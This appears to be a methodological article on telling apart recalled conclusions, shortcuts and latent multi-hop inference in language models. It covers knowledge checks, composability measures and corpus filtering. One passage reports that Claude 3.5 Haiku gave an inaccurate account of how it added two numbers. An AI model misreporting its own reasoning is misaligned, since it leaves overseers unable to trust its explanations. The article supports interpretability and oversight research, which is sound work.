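# How to tell recall of a memorized conclusion from latent multi-step inference in language models

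## Three ways a model can reach a correct two-step answer

A language model learns many facts from its training documents, such as who performed a song or which city is a state's capital, and can usually recall one when asked. Some questions require two facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, use the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" A person would first recall that John Lennon performed the song and then that he married Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question because getting from the song to the answer requires one intermediate entity, Lennon, that the question doesn't name.

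A model that answers "Yoko Ono" at once may have gone through the same two steps internally. It may instead have learned the whole conclusion from a sentence in its training data, or the song's title alone may have been enough to bring up her name. The difference matters for editing, because changing one fact inside a model doesn't change a conclusion the model has stored separately. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, describes failed edits that researchers traced to direct links of this kind. The difference also matters for oversight. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends supervising AI systems by reading their written reasoning, and people who do this need to know how much a model can work out without writing anything down.

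### Entities and relations

A two-hop question starts from a head entity, e1, here the song Imagine. The first relation, r1 ("performer"), leads from it to the bridge entity, e2, which is John Lennon. The second relation, r2 ("spouse"), leads from the bridge to the answer entity, e3, Yoko Ono. In symbols:

e2 = r1(e1) and e3 = r2(e2), so e3 = r2(r1(e1)).

Each link, such as "the performer of Imagine is John Lennon" or "the spouse of John Lennon is Yoko Ono", is an atomic fact. The conclusion, "the spouse of the performer of Imagine is Yoko Ono", is the composed fact. Unfinished sentences can have the same structure. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) prompted a model with "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", where e1 is Dallas, e2 is Texas and e3 is Austin.

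The notation treats a relation as a function with exactly one value, but real relations often have several. Lennon married twice, and other singers have recorded "Imagine," so the question writer must decide in advance which answers count.

### What one forward pass can do

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a position. At every position it holds a vector, the hidden state, and it updates that vector in a series of layers. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 of them. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, a paper from 2026, writes the update at layer l as a sum:

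h(l) = h(l−1) + attention(l) + feed-forward(l).

Each layer adds two terms to the hidden state rather than overwriting it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes both terms. Attention carries information between positions. It compares the hidden state at one position with those at the same and earlier positions, then adds a mixture of their contents weighted by the comparison. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time and behaves rather like a memory. Each of its units adds its own vector when a particular pattern is present in the hidden state. According to Balesni and colleagues, earlier research suggests that much of a model's factual knowledge is stored in the feed-forward parts, with any given fact concentrated in a few neighbouring layers.

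After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix that gives every token in its vocabulary a score, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. A single run through the layers, from first to last, is called a forward pass.

Word order matters because each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. In the Imagine question, "spouse" and "performer" come before the title, so the last token of "Imagine" is the first position where the network has both relations and the head entity. That makes it a natural place to look for a trace of John Lennon.

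A second constraint is the order in which the layers store the facts. To chain the two facts in one pass, the network must retrieve Lennon in an earlier layer than the one that holds the fact about his spouse. If the first fact is in layer 20 and the second is in layer 10, the network retrieves Lennon too late to look up his spouse. Balesni and colleagues point out that facts scattered evenly over the layers would be in the right order about half the time, and more often if the network stores some facts in several places. Layer order alone therefore cannot explain accuracy far below 50%.

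Chain of thought removes the difficulty by splitting the two-hop question into two one-hop questions. If the model can first write "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", the bridge entity becomes part of the input, and the next forward pass can use it from the first layer. Korbak and colleagues describe the written text as working memory, because in a standard transformer it is the only way a result from a late layer can get back to an early one. A no-CoT test prevents this by requiring the answer immediately. An answer of several tokens still takes several forward passes, but the model has to produce the first token of the answer before it has written anything else.

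Some recent models loosen the depth constraint by sending hidden states through the same layers more than once. Raschka explains these looped transformers in a September 2026 article. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, for 44 layer applications in all, so a fact that becomes available too late in the first pass can still be used in the second. The Information, a news outlet, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also uses looping, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. For looped models, "earlier layer" has to mean earlier in the computation, regardless of the layer's number.

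Models used to do badly on two-step questions when they had to answer immediately, even if they knew both atomic facts. This shortfall is known as the compositionality gap, and newer models do much better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports 9.7% accuracy for GPT-4 and 46% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on two-hop questions whose answers are hard to guess. Gemini's accuracy rose to 60% when the prompt ended with a meaningless count from 1 to 300. In an informal test in September 2026, Subramani found that GPT-6 Astra could answer some questions of roughly four or five hops with no reasoning tokens.

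### The three routes

The simplest way to get the Imagine question right is to recall a **stored answer**. The training data included a statement that the singer of Imagine was married to Yoko Ono, and the model recalls this as it would any single fact, without using John Lennon as an intermediate step. In principle, the model could answer correctly without knowing either that Lennon sang Imagine or that he was married to Ono.

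A **shortcut** uses only part of the question. In a subject-object shortcut, the head entity alone suggests the answer. For example, Yoko Ono's name appears so often in writing about "Imagine" that the title makes her name a likely answer. In a relation-object shortcut, the wording of the relations suggests the answer. A question about a performer's spouse makes the names of famous performers' spouses more likely, so Ono is a likely answer whatever the song. Changing the part of the question that the shortcut ignores will expose it. A model that relies on the title will still answer "Yoko Ono" when asked for the mother of the performer of "Imagine". A stored answer is specific to the whole question, so it doesn't lead to this error.

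These two can be hard to tell apart in practice. Balesni and colleagues suggest that when both atomic facts appear in the same document, training can teach a model to predict e3 directly from e1, even if no sentence in the document states the composed fact. A search of the training data for such a sentence would then find nothing, even though the model had learned the direct link.

**Latent inference** is the route that resembles what a person does. Some layers turn "the performer of Imagine" into a representation of John Lennon, and later layers use that representation to retrieve his spouse. Pan and colleagues collect studies that found this sequence in real models, as well as studies in which the first stage succeeded and the second did not. A model can therefore answer wrongly even when it has completed the first stage.

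All of these routes end in the same two words, and a test that counts correct answers cannot separate them. Suppose that stored answers cover a share m of the test questions, that shortcuts cover a different share g, and that the model infers the answer to a fraction c of the rest. Its accuracy is

A = m + g + c(1 − m − g).

A model with 40% accuracy might have stored 40% of the answers and inferred none (m = 0.4, g = 0, c = 0). It might have stored 10%, guessed 10% by shortcut and inferred a quarter of the remainder (m = 0.1, g = 0.1, c = 0.25), since 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.4. Or it could have inferred every answer it got right (m = 0, g = 0, c = 0.4). Adding more questions of the same kind gives a more precise value of A but doesn't determine m, g or c. Standard training doesn't distinguish these cases either, because it scores the predicted token and, as Balesni and colleagues note,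 doesn't take into account how the model arrived at it.

### What each route predicts

The routes come apart when an experimenter changes what the model knows, what it may write, or what happens inside it.

| What the experimenter does | Stored answer | Shortcut | Latent inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a question for which the model lacks one atomic fact | Still correct | Still correct if the cue survives | Fails, apart from lucky guesses |
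| Keeps the composed fact out of training | Fails | Can still succeed | Can still succeed |
| Allows chain of thought | Little gain, since the answer was already available | Corrects bad guesses if the model knows both atomic facts | Little gain where the internal chain works, a large one where it breaks |
| Looks for the bridge entity in the hidden states | No need for it to appear | No need for it to appear | It appears, and before the answer does |
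| Replaces the bridge entity there, say Lennon with Kurt Cobain | Answer stays "Yoko Ono" | Answer stays "Yoko Ono" | Answer changes to "Courtney Love" |

Most of these tests leave another explanation possible. Keeping the composed fact out of training rules out a stored answer, but the model could still use a shortcut. Chain of thought reveals little about how the model reached an answer it already got right without writing out the steps. It is more useful when that answer was wrong, because a correct written solution then shows that the model had the facts but failed to combine them silently. Finding a representation of John Lennon in the hidden states suggests two-step inference, but the phrase "the performer of Imagine" might activate that representation even if the model gets its answer another way. Replacing the representation tests whether the answer depends on it, which gives stronger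 evidence as long as the replacement disturbs nothing else.

A model can also use more than one route at once, though the table treats them as exclusive. Ferrando and colleagues show that a token's final score is a sum of contributions from all over the network, since every layer adds to the same hidden state. A direct association can therefore raise the score for "Yoko Ono" in the same pass as a two-step inference. Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in the Dallas example, in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

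Suppose a shortcut adds 3 points to the score for "Yoko Ono" and latent inference adds 2, for a total of 5. If the strongest rival answer has 4 points, the model needs both routes, and disabling either one changes the answer. If the rival has only 1 point, either route is enough. Deleting the bridge entity then leaves the answer unchanged, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that no inference took place. Measuring how far the scores move is safer than recording only whether the answer changed.

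The experimenter also can't rely on the model's own account of how it reached an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by a kind of table lookup but, when asked for its method, described carrying digits from column to column.

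## Checking that the model knows each atomic fact

A model that has never learned who performed "Imagine" cannot work out who the performer's spouse was. An experimenter who hasn't tested the atomic facts will mistake this missing fact for a failure of reasoning.

Published figures make it easy to mistake missing facts for a weakness at combining facts. For *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built questions of two to four hops from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They kept only the questions for which GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, could recall every fact separately. GPT-J answered 40.5% of these multi-hop questions and Vicuna-7B answered 30.2%, but Vicuna could recall all the necessary facts for only 62.4% of them. If all its correct answers fell within that share, Vicuna answered 30.2/62.4 = 48% of the questions for which it had the facts, a higher rate than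 GPT-J's.

### Asking the single-hop questions

Each two-hop question needs two further prompts, one for each fact. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses unfinished sentences, so the two-hop prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" gives the single-hop prompts "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is". The single-hop prompts should match the two-hop prompt in sentence form, number of worked examples and the instruction to answer immediately. Each prompt also needs a fresh context. If the model has already written "John Lennon" in the same context, it only has to recall his spouse to answer the two-hop question.

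The experimenter has to test both facts for every question, whether or not the model answers the two-hop question correctly. Biran and colleagues did this for the questions a model got wrong, but for those it got right they confirmed only the fact leading to the bridge entity. A model that correctly answered "Yoko Ono" to the two-hop question but couldn't say whom John Lennon married would still have counted as a success.

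Each relation needs more than one wording, because a model can fail to produce a fact when asked "Who performed Imagine?" but produce it when given "The song Imagine was recorded by". The scoring must also accept different names for the same entity. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "NYC" and "New York City", and uses a second language model to judge whether an answer matches the reference. Checking answers against a list of aliases takes less compute, but it can accept wrong answers, such as "Julian Lennon" when any answer containing "Lennon" counts as correct.

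The decoding method, which selects tokens using the model's probabilities, should stay fixed too. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so it normally gives the same answer every time, but that answer isn't always the most probable one overall. Suppose the model gives "Paul" a probability of 0.40 as the first token of the performer's name, split equally between Paul McCartney and Paul Simon, and gives "John" 0.35, almost always followed by "Lennon". Greedy decoding starts with "Paul" and produces a wrong name whose probability is 0.20, although the probability of "John Lennon" is about 0.35.

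The same scoring rule should apply to the atomic facts and the two-hop question. Zhong and colleagues wrote three versions of each multi-hop question and counted a case as correct if the model answered at least one correctly. If a model had an independent 20% chance of answering each version correctly, its expected accuracy under this rule would be 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%.

### Deciding what counts as known

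The simplest rule accepts a fact as known after one correct greedy answer. This takes little compute and applies the same standard to the atomic fact as to the composed fact in the two-hop test, but a model can pass with a lucky guess. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) separates exact recall of a fact from low-confidence guesses and from predictions that rest on a heuristic. For example, a model might call someone Italian because the name sounds Italian, without having stored anything about the person. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing relations whose answers are hard to guess (spouse, manufacturer, record label and author).

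Requiring the model to answer correctly under several prompts filters out more lucky guesses. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) varies the worked examples placed before the question. A fact is HighlyKnown if the model is right every time, MaybeKnown if it is right sometimes, and Unknown if it is never right. The scheme simplifies SliCK, a four-grade classification from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). In that study, the model's accuracy on HighlyKnown facts stayed above 95% after further training, which suggests that these facts are securely stored. Stricter filtering leaves fewer questions, and they lean towards famous people and places.

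Repeated sampling can be a much more lenient test. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) credits Llama 3.1 8B with some knowledge of a biomedical term if at least one of 50 random samples contains the term's correct identifier. This rule is reasonable for identifiers, which a model is very unlikely to guess by chance, but it would be a poor rule for nationalities. If each guess has a 2% chance of being right, the probability that at least one of 50 is right is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

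A single correct answer doesn't show whether the model gave it a probability of 0.9 or 0.2. A probability threshold uses that information, but it penalizes long names because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. With a threshold of 0.6, a one-token answer at 0.8 passes, while a three-token answer at 0.8 per token fails, because 0.8³ = 0.51. Another method is to show the model an answer and measure the probability it gives to "True". SliCK was better than this method at finding facts the model lacked. When both labelled a similar share of facts as unknown, the model later got many more of the facts labelled by the "True" method right than of those labelled by SliCK.

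Two cut-offs separate inference from other routes better than one. The experimenter can count a fact as known only if the model produces it under every template, and as missing only if the model never produces it under any template or in repeated samples. Questions that fall in between go into a separate group. This leaves fewer questions to compare, but it keeps doubtful cases out of both sides of the comparison. The experimenter should set both cut-offs before anyone looks at the two-hop answers.

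### Three measures and whom they select

The older measure is the compositionality gap, which Press and colleagues introduced in work published in 2023. Let K be the set of two-hop questions whose atomic facts the model knows, and R the set it answers correctly. With bars for the number of questions in a set,

compositionality gap = 1 − |R ∩ K| / |K|.

A model that knows both facts for 600 questions and answers 240 of them has a gap of 1 − 240/600 = 60%.

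Latent composability turns the measure round, counting successes, and applies it to a cleaner set. Let V be the questions that remain after the experimenter removes those the model can guess from part of the wording and those with unusable responses, such as a reply that writes out the bridge entity first. With R now counting only answers given without CoT,

latent composability = |R ∩ K ∩ V| / |K ∩ V|.

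Both measures score each model on a different set of questions, depending on which facts it knows. A model with little knowledge is scored only on famous facts, while a model with more knowledge is also scored on obscure ones. Suppose the weaker model knows the facts for 200 questions, all about famous entities, and answers 80 of them correctly (40%). The stronger model knows the facts for the same 200 questions and answers 120 correctly (60%), but it also knows the facts for 300 obscure questions and answers 60 of those correctly (20%). Its overall score is 180/500 = 36%, so it ranks below the weaker model despite doing better on the 200 questions they share.

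Comparative latent composability removes this distortion by giving all models the same questions. If S contains the questions that belong to K and V for every model in the comparison, then for model i

comparative latent composability = |Rᵢ ∩ S| / |S|.

In the example, comparing the models on S gives 60% and 40%, which is the right order. But this introduces a selection effect. S contains only questions whose facts even the least knowledgeable model knows, so the result describes well-known facts and may not hold for obscure ones. S also shrinks with each added model. If five models each know both facts for 600 of 1,000 questions, and their knowledge is unrelated, only 1,000 × 0.6⁵ ≈ 78 questions remain. Real models learn from similar text, so the overlap should be larger, but the experimenter still needs to report its size.

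*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* shows how much the choice of facts can matter. On the full set of two-hop questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% and Claude Opus 4 scored 31%. On a subset that Greenblatt thought relied on more prominent facts, Opus 4 rose to 52% and Gemini fell to 53%, which cut Gemini's lead from 29 points to one. The worked examples in the prompt also changed, so the facts may not explain the whole shift. Greenblatt's tentative explanation is that Gemini is much better at recalling obscure award winners.

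### Using questions with a missing fact as a control

Questions where the model fails the knowledge check can be used to estimate how often it would be right without any inference. If the model lacks one of the atomic facts, it can't complete the chain, so its correct answers should come from stored answers, shortcuts or luck.

The counts below are illustrative. In each case there are 1,000 two-hop questions, and the model knows both facts for 600 of them.

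| Case | Correct when the model knows both facts | Correct when it lacks at least one |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 600 (15%) | 60 of 400 (15%) |
| B | 240 of 600 (40%) | 60 of 400 (15%) |
| C | 240 of 600 (40%) | 152 of 400 (38%) |

In case A the model does equally well whether or not it has the facts, so there is no evidence of inference yet. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4.5 to +4.5 percentage points, so the model could still be doing a little inference.

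In case B, if other routes also produce correct answers to 15% of the questions where the model knows both facts, they account for 90 of its 240 successes. The other 150 come from the 510 questions that those routes didn't solve, so the rate of latent inference is 150/510 = 29%. Case C has the same headline accuracy as case B but provides almost no evidence of inference, because the model does nearly as well when it doesn't know the facts.

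The calculation for case B assumes that shortcuts are equally common in both groups. Often they aren't, because a model is more likely both to know facts about famous entities and to guess answers about them correctly. Suppose a model never infers anything but gets 40% of famous questions and 5% of obscure ones right through shortcuts. If the known group contains 500 famous and 100 obscure questions, and the missing group contains 100 famous and 300 obscure, the model answers 205 of 600 (34%) correctly in the known group and 55 of 400 (14%) in the missing group. The 20-point difference comes entirely from fame. Comparing famous questions with famous ones and obscure with obscure would remove it, so the experimenter should match the groups on relation and on how often the entities appear in text.

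Text that could teach a model such shortcuts is common. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, searched Wikipedia for the head and answer entities of 3,000 MQuAKE questions and found them together in more than two thirds of cases. One question asks where the manufacturer of Fanta has its headquarters. A model could answer "Atlanta" because it associates the city with Fanta, without knowing that Coca-Cola makes the drink.

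A wrong bridge entity can also lead to the right answer. A model that misidentifies the performer of "Imagine" as Paul McCartney will still correctly give the performer's birthplace as Liverpool, because Lennon was born there too. The control would wrongly count this as a shortcut, although it is latent inference from a false premise. Such cases are rare for relations such as spouse, where few people share an answer.

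### The MQuAKE split

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, sorted MQuAKE questions by how GPT-J and Llama 3 8B answered them with greedy decoding.

| Model | Category | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Correct | 233 | 133 | 42 | 408 |
| GPT-J | Incorrect | 298 | 366 | 178 | 842 |
| GPT-J | Missing | 562 | 605 | 460 | 1,627 |
| Llama 3 8B | Correct | 609 | 330 | 275 | 1,214 |
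| Llama 3 8B | Incorrect | 420 | 477 | 397 | 1,294 |
| Llama 3 8B | Missing | 301 | 451 | 168 | 920 |

A case is "correct" if the model answered the multi-hop question and all its single-hop questions correctly, and "incorrect" if it failed only the multi-hop question. On two-hop questions whose facts it knew, GPT-J succeeded in 233 of 531 cases (44%) and Llama in 609 of 1,029 (59%). Including the cases in which a model failed a single-hop question would lower these rates to 21% for GPT-J and 46% for Llama. More than a third of the resulting gap between the models would come from GPT-J's missing knowledge rather than weaker reasoning.

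The label "missing" covers only cases in which the model failed both the multi-hop question and at least one single-hop question. A correct multi-hop answer despite a missing fact belongs to no category. Liu and colleagues call such answers shortcuts but don't count them, so the table lacks the number needed for the control. Using "missing" as the control group would give a success rate of zero by definition, and every correct answer in the known group would then look like inference.

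The table's totals are 2,877 for GPT-J and 3,428 for Llama. Liu and colleagues don't state how many questions they started with, but if both models faced the same ones, the table omits at least 551 of GPT-J's results. Those would be right answers with a missing fact, and the control rate would be at least 551/(551 + 1,627) = 25%. GPT-J's success rate with all facts known, over all hop counts, is 408/1,250 = 33%, which would leave only a small difference to attribute to inference.

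GPT-J's 1,627 missing cases are also puzzling because Zhong and colleagues built MQuAKE from facts that GPT-J could recall when given a prompt with eight worked examples. Liu and colleagues don't describe their single-hop prompt, but a different prompt or stricter answer matching probably explains why GPT-J failed their check on facts it had recalled in the earlier one.

### Facts that the model misses alone and recalls in context

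This instability supports an objection to the control. A model may fail to produce a fact when asked directly and still use it inside a longer question. For example, "The spouse of John Lennon is" might lead the model to his first wife, Cynthia, while the mention of "Imagine" in the two-hop question leads it to Yoko Ono. Some of the successes in the missing group would then be real inferences.

Gekhman and colleagues show that models can hold facts they don't produce. They gave three open models roughly 1,700 factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They then trained a simple classifier on the models' hidden states to score candidate answers. In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model hadn't generated it in 1,000 attempts. Even a strict sampling test would therefore miss some facts the model holds. But a latent chain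 requires the model to retrieve a fact, which is harder than ranking a supplied answer.

Liu and colleagues offer some evidence on the other side. In their missing cases, the early entities of the chain were harder to read from the hidden states during the multi-hop question, as one would expect if the model lacked the facts. But those cases include only multi-hop questions the model failed, so they exclude any it answered correctly by recalling the facts in context.

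Unlike a mismatch in fame, errors in sorting the questions can hide inference but can't create the appearance of it. Suppose the model does have both facts available in context for a fraction u of the missing group, and the groups are otherwise alike. The difference between their success rates then shrinks by a factor of 1 − u. In case B, a u of 0.4 would raise the missing group's rate from 15% to 25% and cut the difference from 25 points to 15. Lucky guesses in the known group also shrink the difference, because they admit questions for which no chain is possible. Using the group with no correct answers in repeated sampling keeps u as low as the experimenter can get it.

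### Facts that the model knows but cannot use

A model can pass this check and still fail to use the fact in a chain. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, each only on chains whose every fact that model had answered correctly. Without chain of thought, they completed 37–64% of the two-hop chains from memory. When the prompt stated the facts, with invented names and 16 decoy chains mixed in, all three completed every two-hop chain. The models could evidently follow two links in a single question, so their difficulty was in using facts from memory.

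For example, a question that names John Lennon lets the early layers start retrieving his wife's name, whereas the two-hop question leaves that retrieval to later layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied small models trained from scratch and found that the upper layers had learned something simpler from single facts, which was to turn an answer that lower layers had already retrieved into output. They could do this without learning to look up a spouse from a representation of Lennon.

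Training can also change a model's ability to combine facts without changing its ability to recall them. In a synthetic experiment in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), accuracy on two-hop questions rose and later declined, even though the model still recalled both facts. The decline arose in the second step.

Biran and colleagues tested the timing explanation on pretrained models. They took questions that a model had failed despite knowing both facts, copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one, and resumed the computation from there. For up to 66% of these questions, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. Using the same pair for every question would correct at most that share. The result still suggests that many of the failures occurred because the model retrieved a fact too late to use it. Letting the model write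 out its steps is another way to check such cases.

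## Checking that training did not supply the composed answer

A model that can recall both atomic facts may also have been trained on text that states the composed fact. To rule this out, an experimenter has to show that the composed fact is absent from the training data, which most developers of large models don't publish. Researchers therefore search public text in place of the training data, ask the question with part of it missing, or combine facts that nobody is likely to have put together.

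### The SOCRATES dataset

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) combines the first two methods to build SOCRATES, a set of two-hop questions meant to rule out shortcuts. One question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The head entity is Johansson, the bridge is 1984, and the answer is the United States, because Los Angeles held the Games that year. But Johansson is an American actress, so many pages mention her and the United States together, and a model could give the right answer without retrieving 1984.

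The first step was to choose suitable pairs of relations. A person's birth city followed by that city's country is a poor pair, since most biographies give both. A person's birth year followed by an event of that year is better, because writers rarely connect the person with the event.

The researchers then removed cases in which the bridge is easy to infer from the head entity. For example, a model can tell from the name alone that the University of Warsaw is in Warsaw, so a question about the university's city effectively has only one hop.

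For each of the roughly 100,000 remaining candidates, the researchers searched a proxy corpus of 4.8 billion documents and dropped the candidate if any document contained both the head and the answer entity. This left 7,232 candidates, about 7%. The rule is much stricter than a search for the composed fact, because one shared document is enough to drop a candidate, whatever it says. This guards against the subject-object shortcut, which a model can learn without ever reading the composed fact. The researchers also searched the web, which can turn up pages missing from the proxy corpus.

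A search of the proxy is most likely to find pairs that occur together often. If the proxy held a random half of the documents in a closed model's training data, the search would have a 50% chance of missing a pair that shared one training document, but only a 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, chance of missing a pair that shared ten. But documents are seldom missing at random. If a developer has licensed an archive of books that the proxy lacks entirely, a pair could appear together in a hundred of those books without the search finding it.

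A model can learn a fact even when its subject and answer rarely appear together in training. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia and tested them on single facts at intervals. The largest model learned about 8% of the facts whose subject and answer had appeared together only one to ten times since the previous test.

### Asking with part of the question missing

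A corpus search does not rule out the relation-object shortcut, in which the wording alone suggests the answer. Experimenters check for this shortcut with ablated prompts, which omit the head entity or a relation. They drop the case if the model still gives the right answer.

Biran and colleagues wrote two such prompts for each question. Deleting the head entity gives "The spouse of the performer is", which detects answers the model would give for almost any performer. Deleting the first relation gives "The spouse of Imagine is", which detects a strong link between the song and Yoko Ono. If greedy decoding produced her name from either prompt, they removed the question for that model. The filter removed roughly 10–14% of the 82,020 questions, leaving between 70,334 and 74,056, depending on the model.

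SOCRATES applies the ablated prompts to questions that have already passed the corpus search, and uses them to identify guessable cases, which latent composability excludes. Deleting Johansson from the Olympics question leaves something like "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year of birth?" The United States has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other country, so a model could get this right by naming the most common host. The main difference from the earlier method is that SOCRATES depends less on these prompts. Biran and colleagues had no corpus search, so "The spouse of Imagine is" was their only protection against a direct link from song to spouse.

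Neither version of the test can detect a stored answer. A model that has memorized "the spouse of the performer of Imagine is Yoko Ono" may need the whole phrase to recall it, and will then fail on both fragments just as a model that infers the answer would. The two filters therefore do different jobs:

| Route to the answer | Corpus search | Ablated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | Removes it if the proxy contains a document with both names | Usually miss it |
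| Subject-object shortcut | Removes it on the same condition | Remove it if the link is strong enough to produce the answer |
| Relation-object shortcut | Misses it | Remove it if the answer is the model's first guess |

Filtering with ablated prompts can also remove real inferences. A model might read "The spouse of Imagine is" as asking about the singer's wife, retrieve John Lennon, and then answer Yoko Ono. The filter would count this answer as a shortcut even though the model used the bridge entity. If the ablated prompt instead deletes the head entity, and the model's default guess for an Olympic host is the United States, the filter removes every question with that answer, including those for which the model did work out the year.

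Greedy decoding can make a shortcut look weaker than it is. If the model gives China a probability of 0.35 on the ablated prompt and the correct answer, the United States, 0.30, the case passes, even though a little more evidence from the full question would put the United States first. Recording the probability of the correct answer under each ablated prompt would reveal such cases and let the experimenter check whether the success rate falls with a stricter cut-off.

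Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, added a test for stored answers in which they replaced words in the question with synonyms and treated the answer as memorized if it changed. They also masked the head entity and the relations. For Llama 2 7B, they classified 1,878 of 4,728 two-hop questions (40%) as shortcuts. Of these, 132 failed the synonym test, 728 depended on the wording of the relations and 1,018 depended on the link between head and answer. Llama 2 13B gave similar proportions, with 2,246 shortcuts among 5,530 questions.

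The synonym test is the least convincing of the three. A model that has read a composed fact in several wordings can recall it under a new one, and a fragile two-step inference may fail when "partner" replaces "spouse". So 132 is a poor estimate of how many answers the model had stored.

The 40% from Yang, Sun and colleagues is far above the 10–14% that Biran and colleagues removed, but the two studies seem to have started with different sets of questions. Yang, Sun and colleagues appear to have used mostly questions that the model had answered correctly, whereas Biran and colleagues filtered all their questions, including the many that a model got wrong. A filter that removes 14% of all questions can remove a much larger share of the correctly answered ones, because it removes only questions the model can answer from a fragment. An experimenter should report the share removed from all questions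 and from those answered correctly.

Some shortcuts use every word in a question but ignore the order of the steps. Pan and colleagues describe models that did arithmetic as if the order of operations didn't matter, and whose accuracy fell sharply when the premises came in random order. Reversing the relations in a factual question can show whether a model makes a similar mistake. The mother of Lennon's spouse and the spouse of Lennon's mother are different people, so a model that gives the same name for both has probably ignored the order.

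### How much the filters change the result

Press and colleagues, who introduced the compositionality gap, had already tried to write questions whose answers were unlikely to be in the training data. Their dataset, Compositional Celebrities, contains 8,693 questions that combine a celebrity's birthplace or birth date with a second fact, such as the calling code of the country where the person was born. Both facts are commonly stated, but few people would write down the combination.

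Yang, Kassner and colleagues searched for these questions in Dolma, an open corpus assembled for training language models, and found the head and answer entities in the same document for 7,415 of the 8,693 questions (85.3%). A SOCRATES-style filter would keep only the other 1,278. Press and colleagues may still be right about the combinations, because a page about Frida Kahlo can mention the peso without saying that it is the currency of her birthplace. But for most of the dataset, a model could have learned a direct association between head and answer, so a high score on those questions can't establish latent inference.

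Yang, Kassner and colleagues found that the filters cut measured composability about threefold. The filters also change the mix of questions, and some kinds are much easier than others. GPT-4o reached 84.5% latent composability when the bridge entity was a country and 5.7% when it was a year. The drop therefore does not establish that two thirds of the successes had been shortcuts.

With a gap that wide, the average mainly reflects the proportions of the mix. For a test containing only these two types, GPT-4o's score would be:

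| Questions with a country as bridge | Questions with a year as bridge | Average composability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 13.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 45.1% |
| 90% | 10% | 76.6% |

A filter can therefore lower the average without removing any shortcuts. With 1,000 questions of each type, GPT-4o's average is 45.1%. Suppose the corpus search removes 950 of the country questions and 600 of the year questions. It might well remove more country questions, because texts about a person often mention things connected with their country. If GPT-4o's rates within each type stay the same, it answers about 42 of the 50 remaining country questions and 23 of the 400 remaining year questions. The new average is 65/450 = 14.4%, less than a third of the original, entirely because the mix of questions changed.

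These counts are invented, and shortcuts surely account for part of the real drop. To measure how much, an experimenter has to compare filtered and unfiltered questions within each type. Comparing two models also requires the same mix of question types, and a single average for "latent reasoning" is not very informative without the proportion of each type.

The gap between countries and years is too large for small flaws in the filters to explain, but its cause is less clear. Yang, Kassner and colleagues found that the bridge entity was easier to detect inside the model for question types with higher composability, which is consistent with the first step really succeeding more often for those types. Countries may also be easier to guess, since a person's name is often a clue to their birthplace but not much of one to their birth year. Such guesses can pass the knowledge check.

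### Following a model through training

Open models allow a more direct check. The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 7B with its training data, the order in which the data was used, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Researchers can ask each checkpoint the same question and look up what data it had been trained on.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues used these checkpoints to see when OLMo learned each fact. Among 110 eligible cases, the model eventually answered 13 two-hop questions correctly. In 12 of the 13, it learned both single facts before it gave the composed answer. Latent inference requires this order because a model can't combine facts it hasn't learned, whereas a stored answer could appear at any time, even before the single facts.

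If the model had learned the three facts in random order, the composed one would have come last a third of the time, and the probability of seeing that in at least 12 of 13 cases would be about 1 in 59,000. Rejecting random order doesn't rule out memorization, however. Composed facts are rarer in text than their parts, so a model that memorized all three would also tend to learn the composed one last. The order therefore supports latent inference mainly in combination with the corpus search, which found no document from which the model could have learned the pair.

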